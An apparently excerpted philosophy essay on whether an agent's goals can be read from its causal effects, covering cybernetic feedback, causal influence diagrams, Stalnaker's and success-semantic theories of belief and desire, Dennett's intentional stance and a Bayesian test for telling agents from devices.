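# Meaning and agency: can an agent's goals be defined by its causal influence on its environment?

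## What the question is, and why effects alone do not settle goals

A goal is what a system is trying to bring about, whether or not it succeeds. People use goals to explain why a cat waits at a hole, why a firm cuts its prices and why a missile turns. Philosophers call this kind of explanation *teleology*, and since Aristotle they have argued about whether goals exist in nature or only in our descriptions of it. The modern argument is largely about causes. The question is whether we can infer a system's goals from how it and its surroundings affect each other, without first settling whether it has a mind or what its designer intended.

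A parallel question is what gives a belief, desire or signal its *content*, which is what it is about, or what would make it true or satisfied. If a bee's dance is about nectar, an obvious possible explanation is what the dance leads other bees to do.

### Goals as effects

The simplest proposal defines a system's goal as whatever the system brings about, but this gives the wrong answer in almost every case. Its advantages are that it requires no theory of the mind and that anyone can check it by watching the system.

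A refrigerator warms the kitchen as dependably as it cools the milk, because it pumps heat out of its cabinet into the room and its motor adds some more. Nobody thinks it is trying to heat the room. How often an effect occurs doesn't show whether it is a goal, since side effects can be just as regular. Tugby's book *Teleology* (2024) recounts a similar dispute about the functions of organs. Christopher Boorse explained an organ's normal function by what organs of that type typically contribute to an organism's goals. Karen Neander pointed out that noses commonly hold up spectacles and that heartbeats commonly make sounds by which doctors diagnose illness. Boorse accepted that the nose could by now have taken on a new function. That reply has some appeal for noses, because seeing well is at least good for the person, but it has none for the refrigerator's heating of the kitchen.

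A hunter shoots at a deer but misses and hits a tree. His shot's effect is a hole in the tree, though his goal was to hit the deer. If he instead spends the day stalking a deer that left the valley a week ago, his actions have no effect on the deer, but he is still hunting it.

A river carves a valley, but carving the valley is not its goal. Persistence, in the sense of reaching the same place by whatever route is open, isn't enough to show purpose either. Beckner (1967), in the encyclopedia article *Teleology*, raises the case of a river that keeps flowing towards the sea and goes round every obstacle, and we still wouldn't call reaching the sea its goal.

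Finally, someone might drink poison that he mistakes for water. Unlike the hunter, he does exactly what he planned to do, and it kills him. His goal was to quench his thirst, but nobody can infer that without knowing what he believed was in the glass. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026) gives a similar example, in which a drone delivers pizza using a map that mislabels a highway as the destination, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. An onlooker who knew only the drone's effects would conclude that it was built to obstruct highways.

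### Feedback, and the goal that is not there

The best-known early attempt to rescue the idea of purpose came out of engineering. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) thought the idea had been discredited because people took it to imply a cause that comes later than its effect. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

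They called behaviour purposeful when it may be interpreted as aiming at a final condition, in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism fits this definition. A clock doesn't, because its hands move towards no final condition, even though it runs in good order and its maker had a purpose. The three admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, and they looked for something firmer in *negative feedback*, where the gap between an object's present state and its goal governs what the object does next. The torpedo, for example, uses signals from its target ship to correct its course.

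The feedback account handles the refrigerator fairly well. If someone opens the door, the thermostat senses a warmer cabinet and runs the motor for longer. If someone cools the kitchen by other means, nothing in the refrigerator works to warm it up again. Feedback also allows for one kind of failure. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine built to strike a moving light. It overshoots, swings back too far, overshoots by more, and misses. They compare it with a patient with cerebellar disease who tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth and spills it in ever wider oscillations. Neither reaches the goal, but we can still say what goal the error is measured against.

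Feedback is less good at excluding things that have no goals. *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950), an early critical reply, restated negative feedback as the case where the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing. A pendulum comes close to fitting this description, since gravity pulls it back harder the further it swings. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, treats it as obvious that a woodpecker hunting for grubs has a goal and that a pendulum returning to rest has none.

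George Sommerhoff proposed a remedy, which Beckner explains with an automatic target-tracker. The target could be anywhere whichever way the tracker pointed, so the two are independent. When the target's position nonetheless causes the tracker to turn toward it, two separate processes have become coordinated. A river's direction was never independent of the terrain, so the river does not count as goal-directed. Tugby wonders in *Teleology* whether such remedies are needed, given that their proponents already accept that goal-directedness comes in degrees. Perhaps a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl has a goal to a very slight degree. One can say that, but then we would learn very little from finding out that a thing has a goal, and only the degree would be of interest.

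Israel Scheffler raised a more damaging objection in a 1959 paper and a 1963 book. He argued that purposeful behaviour often fails to reach its goal and that the goal-object may not exist. The 1943 definition requires the behaviour to be related to another object, and feedback requires signals from that object. In Scheffler's best-known case, which *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) retells, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. If the hole is empty, there is no mouse for the cat to be related to or receive signals from. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano had already made this feature a mark of the mental. In the passage that Roderick Chisholm quotes in *Intentional Inexistence*, a mental state is directed upon an object that need not be real. The psychology article *On Having a Goal* adds goals such as world peace, which have no obvious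 counterpart in the person's experience.

Scheffler also argued that if a cat can have a goal without achieving it, we need to explain what makes that goal a mouse rather than a bird. Its crouching is consistent with either.

The natural answer is to look at what the cat *would* do. Had a mouse come out, the cat would have chased and caught it. Tugby works through the trouble this runs into:

- Suppose that at the moment a mouse appeared, the owner would have put down some salmon, and the cat would have turned to that. The conditional is now false, although the cat was waiting for a mouse.
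- Scheffler noticed that the cat would also have gone for a bowl of cream, had there been one. That doesn't make cream the goal of its crouching.
- One can add "provided that nothing gets in the way". But unless somebody can say independently what counts as getting in the way, this comes to saying that the cat would catch the mouse unless it didn't.

The cases don't rule out every definition of this kind, and Tugby doesn't claim they do. But they show that a definition based on "what it would do" needs to specify which circumstances vary and what is held fixed. Formal work on agents has a notation for this.

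### The mouse and the cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a mouse in the middle of a row of squares. Cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees which side the cheese is on, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or doesn't. S is the cheese's side, D (for decision) is the mouse's move, and T (for target) is the result.

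The graph has S on the left, D in the middle and T on the right. An arrow runs from S to D, because what the mouse sees affects where it goes. Arrows also run from D to T and from S to T, because getting the cheese depends on where the mouse went and where the cheese was. No arrow leads back to S, because the mouse's move doesn't shift the cheese.

A graph like this, with a rule for how each variable depends on its direct causes, is a *causal model*. Here the rule for S is a fair coin. The rule for T is that the mouse gets the cheese exactly when its move matches the cheese's side. The rule for D is the mouse's *policy*: it gives the mouse's action, possibly at random, for each thing the mouse may observe. Multiplying the rules gives the probability of any complete course of events:

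P(S, D, T) = P(S) × P(D | S) × P(T | S, D)

A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for the outcomes we take the agent to prefer. MacDermott and colleagues give +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for not getting it. The *expected utility* of a policy is the average of those numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability under the policy. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has an expected utility of 1. One that goes towards it with probability 0.8 has 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. A mouse that moves at random has 0, and so does one that always goes left, although the two behave differently. Scoring the outcomes 10 and 0 instead would rank the policies in the same order, which is why utility functions that differ only in scale and starting point are usually treated as equivalent.

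An *intervention* sets a variable or changes its rule from outside, and leaves the other rules unchanged. Suppose the mouse always goes towards the cheese. If we see it go left, we can be certain that it will get the cheese, because it goes left only when it sees cheese there. If we instead put it on the left ourselves, the chance is one half. We have replaced the rule for D, so the mouse's position no longer carries any information about S, which is still a fair coin. In the formula, the middle factor drops out and the other two stay.

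We can learn more by changing a rule than by setting a value. Levine gives the example of a thermostat whose output is wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature falls, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room even colder. A person using the same switch to warm the room would soon stop pressing it.

So far the model has only variables and arrows. Nothing in it marks D as a choice or T as the thing the mouse wants, so someone has to add those labels. A causal model with its decisions and utilities labelled is called a *causal influence diagram*. The question of when one may add the labels is the same question as before in new notation, and the same four failures recur.

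Suppose that moving left also wakes a sleeping cat. The graph gets a new variable with an arrow from D. The arrows represent both waking the cat and getting the cheese as effects of the move, so identifying the intended one requires more than the arrows. The same notation describes the river as easily as the mouse, with the lay of the land as S and the water's course as D.

Suppose the mouse sees the cheese in a mirror and so always runs the wrong way. Its expected utility is −1, the worst possible, under the true rules, but +1 under the rules the mouse goes by. We therefore need two models, one of the world and one that the agent uses. Levine says explicitly of his drone that the world need not obey the agent's *world-model*, its account of how things work.

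The case of an absent object is easier to explain. A policy covers every observation the mouse might make, including those it never makes, so the mouse can have a rule for what to do if it sees cheese even on a day when there is none.

MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure of *goal-directedness*, the degree to which a system's behaviour is that of something pursuing a goal. They prove that a system scores zero for a utility if no chain of arrows leads from its decisions to anything that utility depends on, so the causal model alone can rule out some goals. This seems right for the mouse and the weather, but wrong for a man who dances to bring rain, unless we use the graph he believes in, where the arrow from dancing to rain exists. MacDermott and colleagues note that tying goals to causal influence is a common view in philosophy but not a universal one.

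### What makes it true, and how anyone could tell

Suppose the cheese has always been on the left and the mouse has always gone left. The mouse may be after the cheese, or it may just go left. A year's record of its movements won't show which, but moving the cheese to the right once very likely will.

That is an answer to how anyone could tell what a system's goal is. Tugby's *Teleology* describes the general method, which is to put the system in different situations and see whether it changes its behaviour to reach the supposed goal. Beckner defends this method against the charge that it is circular because we need a goal in mind to recognise persistence towards it. He argues that we can start with a tentative guess at the goal, use it to work out what persistence would look like, and correct the guess through further observation, improving both as we go. In his example, a pilot who watches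 a rocket keep coming through every evasive turn has no doubt about its goal.

A separate question is what *makes it true* that the mouse wants the cheese. One view is that wanting the cheese consists only in following it under every intervention one could think of. The cybernetic writers leaned towards this view, and so, in a different way, does Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, on which we may credit a system with beliefs and desires when doing so predicts what it does. Tugby explores the reverse view, that goal-directedness is a real property of the animal and the animal would follow the cheese *because* it has that property. It may also be that no statement about an animal's goals is literally true. Samir Okasha's *Goal attributions in biology* asks whether such statements express objective facts, betray an anthropomorphic bias or serve as a valuable heuristic.

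How much we can learn by moving the cheese depends on which of these views is right. If wanting is a pattern of behaviour, enough interventions should in principle reveal what the mouse wants. If the goal lies in something inside the animal, behaviour is only evidence of it, and two mice that act alike may want different things. A biologist who thinks that natural selection gave an animal its goals may be quite sure what makes a claim about its goal true, but still be unable to tell from the animal itself which goal it has.

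## Desires as dispositions to bring things about

If the man who mistook poison for water had been right about the glass, he would have quenched his thirst, which is a reason to say that quenching it was his goal. Robert Stalnaker, a philosopher of language and mind, built an account of desire on this idea in *Inquiry* (1984). On his account, someone desires that P if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to make P true in a world where their beliefs were true. Similarly, someone believes that P if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires in a world where P and their other beliefs were true. Stanley's *"Assertion" and Intentionality* calls this the forward-looking aspect of the theory, because it defines both states by what they dispose a person to do.

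The reference to beliefs handles several counterexamples to the idea that goals are effects. If the deer were still in the valley, as the hunter believes, his stalking would tend to bring him within range of it. Likewise, the rain-dancer's steps would bring rain if the world worked as he thinks. The hunter who shoots and misses may have no false beliefs about the deer or the rifle, but his case still fits because the account only requires that his action "tend" to bring about what he wants. Aiming at a deer and firing tends to hit it, even if this shot didn't.

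Speaks (2003), in *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, points out that the definition would be too strong if it required success in every world where the agent's beliefs are true. He reads Stalnaker as meaning the one among those worlds that is most like ours. He also takes the desires to be the ones the agent actually has, not the ones they would have in that world.

A bigger gap is that this account doesn't exclude side effects that the agent foresees. A woman who drives to work knows that her car will burn petrol. She is disposed to act in ways that would burn petrol if her beliefs were true, but she doesn't want to burn it.

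### The umbrella and the circle

A man takes an umbrella as he leaves the house. Presumably he wants to stay dry, and he believes that it will rain and that the umbrella will keep the rain off. But he might instead want to get soaked, and believe that umbrellas collect rain and pour it on whoever is underneath. If that belief were true, carrying an umbrella would tend to get him soaked. His action fits both desires equally well if we pair each with the right belief.

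Watching him for longer doesn't obviously help, because if he also shelters under awnings, we can credit him with an equally odd belief about awnings. We can reinterpret the mouse that always runs towards the cheese in the same way. We reverse its utility function, so that it wants to avoid cheese, and also reverse its beliefs about which moves get cheese. Every policy then has the same expected utility as before, so the mouse's choices are equally good, given its beliefs and desires, under either interpretation.

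So we need to know what the man believes before we can say what he wants, and vice versa. Such interdependent definitions aren't always empty. Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, considers a technique, associated with Frank Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis, for defining several terms at once by their roles in a single theory. But he argues that two clauses like these don't supply enough of a theory. They establish that two kinds of state combine to produce behaviour, and that the behaviour gives states of one kind a certain property when states of the other kind have another property. They don't settle which kind is belief and which is desire, or which property is truth and which is fulfilment.

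Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel think the circle is harmless as long as we have independent evidence of what someone believes or wants. Shojaeenejad answers that this would reduce the account to a rule for attributing beliefs and desires, when the aim was to explain what it is to have them. That seems right, because the evidence would let us work out what the man with the umbrella believes and wants, but something else would make it true that he believes and wants those things.

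### Where beliefs come from

Stalnaker relied on a relation he called *indication* as well as on action. On his account, a belief that P is a state that, under optimal conditions, we would be in only because P, or something that entails P, is true. A tree's rings indicate its age in much the same way.

On this theory, a state gets its content from what it indicates, and its connection to action makes it a belief. Speaks notes that without the connection to action, we would have to say that warm pavement has beliefs about the air above it. Stalnaker makes the same point with a bald head shiny enough to reflect its surroundings.

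This separates the two stories about the umbrella. When the man's eyes and mind are working well, the state that sends him to the umbrella stand is one he gets into because umbrellas keep people dry, not because they soak people, since they don't. We can therefore work out what he believes without knowing what he wants, and then infer what he wants from what he does. This removes the circularity, provided that we can describe optimal conditions without mentioning anyone's beliefs or desires.

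That isn't easy. The theory needs optimal conditions because people make mistakes. Someone who sees a cat on a dark night may take it for a dog. If the content of a state were simply whatever causes it, this state would be about dogs or cats on dark nights, and the person wouldn't be mistaken at all. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. Optimal conditions solve it by excluding dark nights, but they also have to exclude illusions, and the natural way to describe an illusion is as an experience that represents the world as it isn't. That description already uses the notion of content. (Some philosophers look to the past instead, and take the content from the causes that shaped the state in the individual or its species.)

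Speaks also argues that optimal conditions create what he calls the *conjunction problem*. Suppose that someone under optimal conditions believes there is a fire engine in front of her. She is in that state because there is a fire engine there and because conditions are optimal. If she had been drugged or deceived, she might not have been in that state. So the state indicates that there is a fire engine *and* that conditions are optimal, and by Stalnaker's definition she believes both. Since the argument works for any belief, nobody could believe anything without also believing that they were in optimal conditions. But people can believe things while thinking that some of their beliefs are false.

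An obvious reply is to treat optimal conditions as background and exclude them from what a state indicates. Speaks answers that these conditions consist of many separate facts, such as that the person's retinal nerve is attached and that her visual system is working, and that each of these helps explain why she is in the state. We would have to exclude all of them. But people do sometimes believe that their eyesight is working, and the theory could not then account for that belief.

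He also gives a stranger counterexample, in which a man wrongly believes that his brain consists entirely of silicon. If beliefs are brain states, the account requires a possible situation in which the man is in the same brain state because his brain is silicon. No such situation is possible, because being in that state requires having ordinary brain tissue.

These objections seriously weaken indication as a definition of belief. They are less effective against using it to rule out the story about the man who wants a soaking, because any sensible description of optimal conditions would exclude his belief about umbrellas. But fixing the man's beliefs still doesn't settle exactly what he wants. He may know that the umbrella will keep him dry, protect his suit and occupy one of his hands, and carrying it is consistent with wanting any of these.

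### Truth as what makes action succeed

*Success semantics* starts instead with what beliefs enable people to do. J. T. Whyte (1990) developed it from Ramsey's 1927 work on the relation between true belief and successful action. According to Whyte, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that an action caused jointly by that belief and a desire will fulfil the desire.

Shojaeenejad gives the example of someone who wants exactly one desk in his room and turns down a friend's offer of a desk. Turning it down gets him what he wants if there is already a desk in the room, so he believes there is one. If somebody has taken the desk away, his belief is false and he ends up with no desk.

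But an action usually depends on several beliefs. Someone who walks to a shop for bread believes that it is a bakery, that it is open and that she has enough money. Whyte therefore begins with the whole set of beliefs behind an action, and takes the content of the set to be the condition that guarantees success. To find the content of one belief, he looks for what is common to the success conditions of every set it could belong to. The belief that the shop is a bakery might also combine with a desire for a recipe, and lead her to phone a friend who works there. The success conditions in both cases include the shop being a bakery.

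Robert Brandom objected that true beliefs don't guarantee success, because people also fail through ignorance. Someone might go home to use his laptop and find it where he expected, but ruined by an electrical fault. Whyte replied that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way, and that in this case that belief was false. Critics answered that people often act without being sure that it will work, and that if the same belief accompanies every action, its success conditions will have almost nothing in common. Whyte then made the belief specific to each action, for example that if my other beliefs are true and I walk to that shop, I will get bread. This gives the belief some content, but it requires people to have many extra beliefs, mainly to preserve the claim that true beliefs guarantee success.

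Bence Nanay proposed giving up the guarantee. On his version, the truth of a representation only has to *raise the probability* that actions based on it will succeed, but it must do so regardless of what else is going on in the agent's mind. If it did so only when the agent's other beliefs were true, we would first have to know the content of those beliefs.

Nanay applied this only to perceptual states that directly guide movement. Someone wearing distorting goggles may know where a basket is and still throw the ball to one side of it, which suggests that something other than her beliefs is guiding her arm. Shojaeenejad thinks the restriction is unnecessary. He applies the idea to whole sets of beliefs, then uses Whyte's method to find the content of each one.

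The weaker condition also allows for luck. A man who wants exactly one plant pot at home buys one, forgetting that he already has one on his desk. Before he gets back, a thief steals the first pot. He got what he wanted because of his false belief, but acting on such beliefs doesn't usually work so well.

However, many facts raise the probability that an action will succeed without being what the agent's belief is about. Lifting a laptop is more likely to work if the laptop is where it appears to be, and also if nobody has glued it to the desk. Comparing different actions excludes the absence of glue from the belief's content, because glue makes no difference to someone who only wants to point at the laptop. It doesn't so easily exclude facts that help with almost every action, such as the agent's staying conscious for the next minute. This is close to the conjunction problem that Speaks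 raises for Stalnaker, and requiring success to be probable rather than certain doesn't solve it.

### Desires that go away

Whyte's definition of belief relies on the fulfilment of desires, so it needs an account of desire that doesn't depend on belief. In a second paper (1991) he looked for basic desires from which the rest could be built up. He began with Bertrand Russell's idea that a desire goes away when you get what you want. Ludwig Wittgenstein had objected that desires also go away for other reasons. A hungry man may lose his appetite after watching a disgusting video, but the video wasn't what he wanted.

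Whyte answered by adding reinforcement. Someone who gets hungry late at night and finds an all-night restaurant is more likely to order from it the next time. The man who lost his appetite is no more likely to watch another such video when he gets hungry. A basic desire is therefore a desire for whatever would both end it and reinforce the behaviour that ended it. The reinforcement need not happen, as long as it would in the right circumstances.

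If this works, it offers another way to decide between the two stories about the umbrella. Suppose the man has a basic desire to feel dry. Arriving home dry will end the desire and strengthen his habit of carrying an umbrella. If he wants to feel soaked, arriving home dry will leave that desire as strong as ever, and nothing will have reinforced the habit. His behaviour after many walks in the rain may therefore distinguish the two stories, even though a single walk is consistent with both.

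But the definition makes even a desire for cherries a desire for cherries or imitation cherries, because imitations that taste exactly right would also end the desire and reinforce eating them. Whyte replied that we should consider only what would go on satisfying the desire however much the person's senses improved. Anandi Hattiangadi objected that we can't say which improvements are relevant without knowing what the person wants. Being able to tell real cherries from imitations is relevant only if she wants real ones. Shojaeenejad adds that sharper senses might change her desires, making her want only particular kinds of cherry.

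His own solution begins with what he calls *immediate desires*, such as a desire for a cherry-like taste. Real and imitation cherries both provide the taste, so the desire is for exactly what satisfies it. These desires give the first beliefs their content through the success of the actions they lead to. Those beliefs then help fix the content of further desires, including the desire for real cherries, and so on.

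This avoids the problem of the imitation cherries, but it makes every other goal depend on desires about the agent's own experiences. A firm that cuts its prices has no tastes or sensations, and neither does a missile. This is a serious drawback for anyone who hoped to define goals without first settling whether a system has a mind. In any case, the account was designed for creatures with beliefs and desires.

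### Contents that are true in the same worlds

Stalnaker's definitions also have trouble distinguishing contents that can't differ in truth. Pettit (1998), in *Practical Belief and Philosophical Theory*, explains a version that covers all of a person's beliefs at once. The content of the whole belief state is the set of *possible worlds*, or complete ways things could be, in which the person's behaviour best satisfies their desires. The person believes that P if P is true in all of those worlds.

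Mathematical truths hold in every possible world. It follows that everyone believes all of mathematics, including Fermat's last theorem, and every consequence of anything they believe. Speaks adds that nobody could have held a false mathematical belief.

Desires have the same problem. One draughtsman wants to draw a triangle with three equal sides, and another wants to draw one with three equal angles. In ordinary plane geometry, anything that brings about either triangle also brings about the other, so by Stalnaker's definition the two draughtsmen want the same thing. They may still behave differently, with one using a ruler and the other a protractor.

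Stalnaker accepted that necessarily equivalent contents are identical. In the passages that Stanley quotes, he argues that beliefs and desires explain action by distinguishing between possibilities, and that how a person represents those possibilities is not part of the content. He admitted that some examples seemed to show he was wrong, but he thought he had an argument for his view, so he tried to explain the examples away.

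One of Stalnaker's suggestions is that a student who seems not to believe Fermat's last theorem does believe it, but doesn't believe that the *sentence* expressing it is true. The sentence could have meant something else, so its truth isn't necessary. Hartry Field replied that a student who understands the sentence also has a belief about it, namely that it is true if and only if no whole numbers fit Fermat's equation. Since no whole numbers could fit the equation, this belief is true in exactly the same worlds as the belief that the sentence is true. So by Stalnaker's own standard, she believes the sentence is true after all.

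He also suggested that people keep their beliefs in separate compartments. Someone may believe two premises without ever putting them together, and so miss the conclusion. This plausibly explains many oversights, but not those where the conclusion follows from a single belief, as in Field's example. Stalnaker could say that the draughtsmen have the same goal but represent it differently. Whether he would be wrong depends on whether we want a goal to include how the agent thinks of it, or only what the agent is trying to bring about.

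### Milk, but not spoiled milk

Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, describe Millie, who says that she wants some milk but that the milk in the refrigerator has gone off. She could easily get to the refrigerator, but she stays where she is. If wanting to drink milk meant being disposed to do what she believes will result in her drinking milk, she would be disposed to drink the spoiled milk, and she isn't. Stalnaker's definition is among the principles of this kind that they reject.

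They conclude that the words after "wants" don't tell us exactly what would satisfy the desire. It is true that Millie wants to drink milk, but the desire she has is more specific, perhaps a desire to drink fresh milk. They consider several ways to resist this conclusion:

- Perhaps Millie was speaking loosely. Somebody who lives just outside Paris may say at a party abroad that she lives in Paris, but she will take it back if pressed. Millie has no need to take anything back, because she wants milk and she wants fresh milk.
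- Perhaps she is disposed to drink the spoiled milk, but her wish not to be ill prevents her. Grant and Phillips-Brown answer that nothing about spoiled milk attracts her in the first place. They also offer the case of Trina, who wants to have a tree planted to block her view of a neighbour's statue, and can get only a bonsai. She has nothing against the bonsai. She just doesn't care whether anyone plants it, so there is no competing desire to explain why she does nothing.
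- Perhaps people are disposed to do what will make them *feel* satisfied, and spoiled milk wouldn't. But someone may work to be remembered after death without expecting to feel anything about it, then or now.

The case of Trina seems the most convincing, since it doesn't depend on how disgusting one finds the milk.

Stalnaker might reply that what a person wants is relative to a set of relevant possibilities, as he says in a remark from *Inquiry* that van Rooy quotes in *Some analyses of pro-attitudes*. If nobody has spoiled milk in mind, wanting milk and wanting fresh milk are the same. That works for most conversations about milk, but not for this one, because Millie has just mentioned the spoiled milk herself.

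Van Rooy has a similar example, of a man who wants a beer but not a warm one. He considers the rule that someone wants P if the best outcomes they think possible in which P is true are among the best they think possible overall. This gives the right answer for the beer, because the best outcomes with a beer are those with a cold one. But if Millie is certain that she can get only spoiled milk, the rule implies that she doesn't want milk at all. To avoid this, the rule would have to include outcomes that she has ruled out, which van Rooy allows for some desires.

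Grant and Phillips-Brown keep a narrower principle. If P is exactly what it would take to satisfy one of someone's desires, that person is disposed to do what they believe will bring P about. The word "exactly" matters because Millie would satisfy her desire for fresh milk if she drank some while poisoning her mother, but she isn't disposed to do that.

This principle explains why Millie stays in her chair. It lets us infer what she is disposed to do from what she wants, but not the reverse, and Grant and Phillips-Brown don't assume that desires *are* dispositions. If there were fresh milk in the refrigerator, Millie would also be disposed to do something she knew would dirty a glass, even though she doesn't want a dirty glass.

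## Goals as whatever best predicts behaviour

Stalnaker had to explain where beliefs come from before he could say what anyone wants. The philosopher Daniel Dennett instead assigned beliefs and desires together, and judged the whole assignment by how well it predicted the system's behaviour.

Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, we use its materials and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we ignore the materials and assume that it will work as it was meant to. Most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery, but they would need the physical stance to predict what it would do if it were pumped full of liquid helium. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its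 situation, and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

By default, we assume that the system believes the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has given it the chance to learn. We also assume that people have ordinary desires, such as for food, comfort and survival. We can attribute false beliefs and self-destructive desires too, but each one needs a special explanation, such as an illusion or a lie. This lets us choose between the two stories about the man with the umbrella. Anyone who has lived with rain ought to know what umbrellas do, and people usually prefer to be dry. The story in which he wants to get wet needs one special explanation for his belief about umbrellas and another for his desire.

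Dennett holds that if the intentional stance reliably predicts much of a system's behaviour, that system is a believer in the fullest sense, and that having beliefs and desires consists of nothing more. The stance works on people almost all the time, on clams and chess computers to some extent, and even a little on lightning. An electrician told Dennett how to protect a water pump by supposing that lightning always wants the best route to the ground but is sometimes tricked into taking a worse one.

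### The lectern and the Martians

One worry is that this definition would count everything as having goals. Dennett raises it himself, using the lectern in his lecture room. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett answers that we already knew the lectern would do nothing and picked the belief and the desire to fit, so the stance gave us no new predictive power. With people, animals and computers, the stance often gives us predictions that we could get in no other practical way.

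But this seems to make the difference between a person and a lectern depend on how clever the observer is. Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who can predict everything on Wall Street from the movements of its particles. They could predict us without the intentional stance, just as an engineer can predict a thermostat without it. Would we then have no beliefs from their point of view?

Dennett thinks the Martians would be missing something. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, and anyone who doesn't see what these have in common has missed a real regularity. Dennett also imagines a Martian and a human listening to a woman on the phone. She learns that someone is bringing the boss home within the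 hour, and she asks the caller to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among much else, the braking that avoids a collision five miles away, and he has no idea how the human did it.

Dennett's early paper *Intentional Systems* (1971) says that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour. This seems to make goals depend entirely on the observer. Dennett later argued that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work if we did is an objective fact.

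### Patterns in the dots

Philosophers went on asking whether this made goals real or merely useful. Dennett had compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Among critics of the comparison, Peter Smith thought centres of gravity were useful fictions, and Fred Dretske thought they were real. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett tried to say what makes any pattern real, regardless of whether abstract objects in general are real.

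He printed six frames of 900 dots. The same program produced all of them by printing ten black dots, then ten white dots, and so on, to make five black bars. He added random noise to each, much more to some than to others. The bars are obvious in the cleanest frame and invisible in the noisiest. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. For a clean frame, sending the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions takes far fewer. The list gets longer as the noise increases, and for the noisiest frame the rule saves nothing.

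Dennett concludes that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a dot-by-dot copy, whether or not anyone can come up with that description. So a pattern can exist even if no creature has the senses or interests to notice it.

He extends this to goals with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, one could build a computer out of these cells and have it play chess. Someone who knew only the rule could predict the grid perfectly, but they would have to calculate the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. If they also knew that the computer was playing chess, they could predict its next move by working out the best move for White. This prediction would sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine, but it would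 take far less work.

Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs would be real only if the pattern we see in behaviour came from matching structures in the brain. Dennett replied with another set of frames. He started with dots scattered more thickly around five centres, with no edges anywhere, then repeatedly placed a small window on the frame at random and gave every dot inside it the majority colour. Bars with fairly sharp edges appeared, although there was no clean original. The example shows that a pattern can be real without a copy of it existing in the process that produced it. It doesn't show that Fodor was wrong about brains, and Dennett doesn't claim it does.

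However, the same test allows two conflicting patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones betting on what Ella will do, each using his own account of her beliefs and desires. They mostly agree, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Brown wins that bet, but he may have lost others, such as whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Both men may do far better than chance in the long run. In that case, according to Dennett, no deeper fact settles which of them has described her real beliefs, though this is harder to accept when they disagree about something as serious as suicide.

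*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter criterion, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If a system has the pattern properly, a short program should be able to compute the interpretation. That would exclude many contrived interpretations, but it's not obvious that it would exclude Brown's or Jones's.

Finding a pattern in a system's behaviour also doesn't show that the system has a goal. A short description of a pendulum's swing can replace a great deal of data without mentioning goals. On this approach, to say that a system has goals, we need to compare the best description that mentions goals with the best one that doesn't.

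### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. They call a system a *device* when we describe it by a rule that takes inputs to outputs, and an *agent* when we describe it by a utility function that it optimises. We can describe any system either way, but one description may be much better. Newton's laws directly explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that it wants to reach the ground does not. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. The neural network that picks moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers when described as a device, but we can describe it much more simply as an agent whose goal is to win at Go.

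They begin with even odds and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The probability of the behaviour given a device is its average probability under many possible devices, weighted by how plausible each device was beforehand. The probability given an agent is the same kind of average over possible agents, which requires a prior over utility functions and a model of how an agent with a given utility function chooses.

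In theory, one could use Ray Solomonoff's prior. It gives a hypothesis that takes ℓ bits to write as a program a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This penalises a long, contrived utility function that happens to fit everything the system did.

We can describe any agent as a device by combining its utility function with an *interpreter*, a program that takes any goal and works out the best actions for it. If the interpreter takes c bits, then under this prior the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2^c to 1, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues consider a *speed prior*, which also penalises programs that take a long time to run. But this prior penalises devices for their computation and doesn't penalise agents for their planning, so everything may look like an agent. To compensate, the researchers suggest a larger penalty on utility functions, for example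 by counting their length twice. That may be sensible, but we can't determine from the system's behaviour how large the penalty should be.

For the choice model, they assume that an agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random among the rest (an *ε-greedy* policy). They average over the possible values of ε rather than fixing one.

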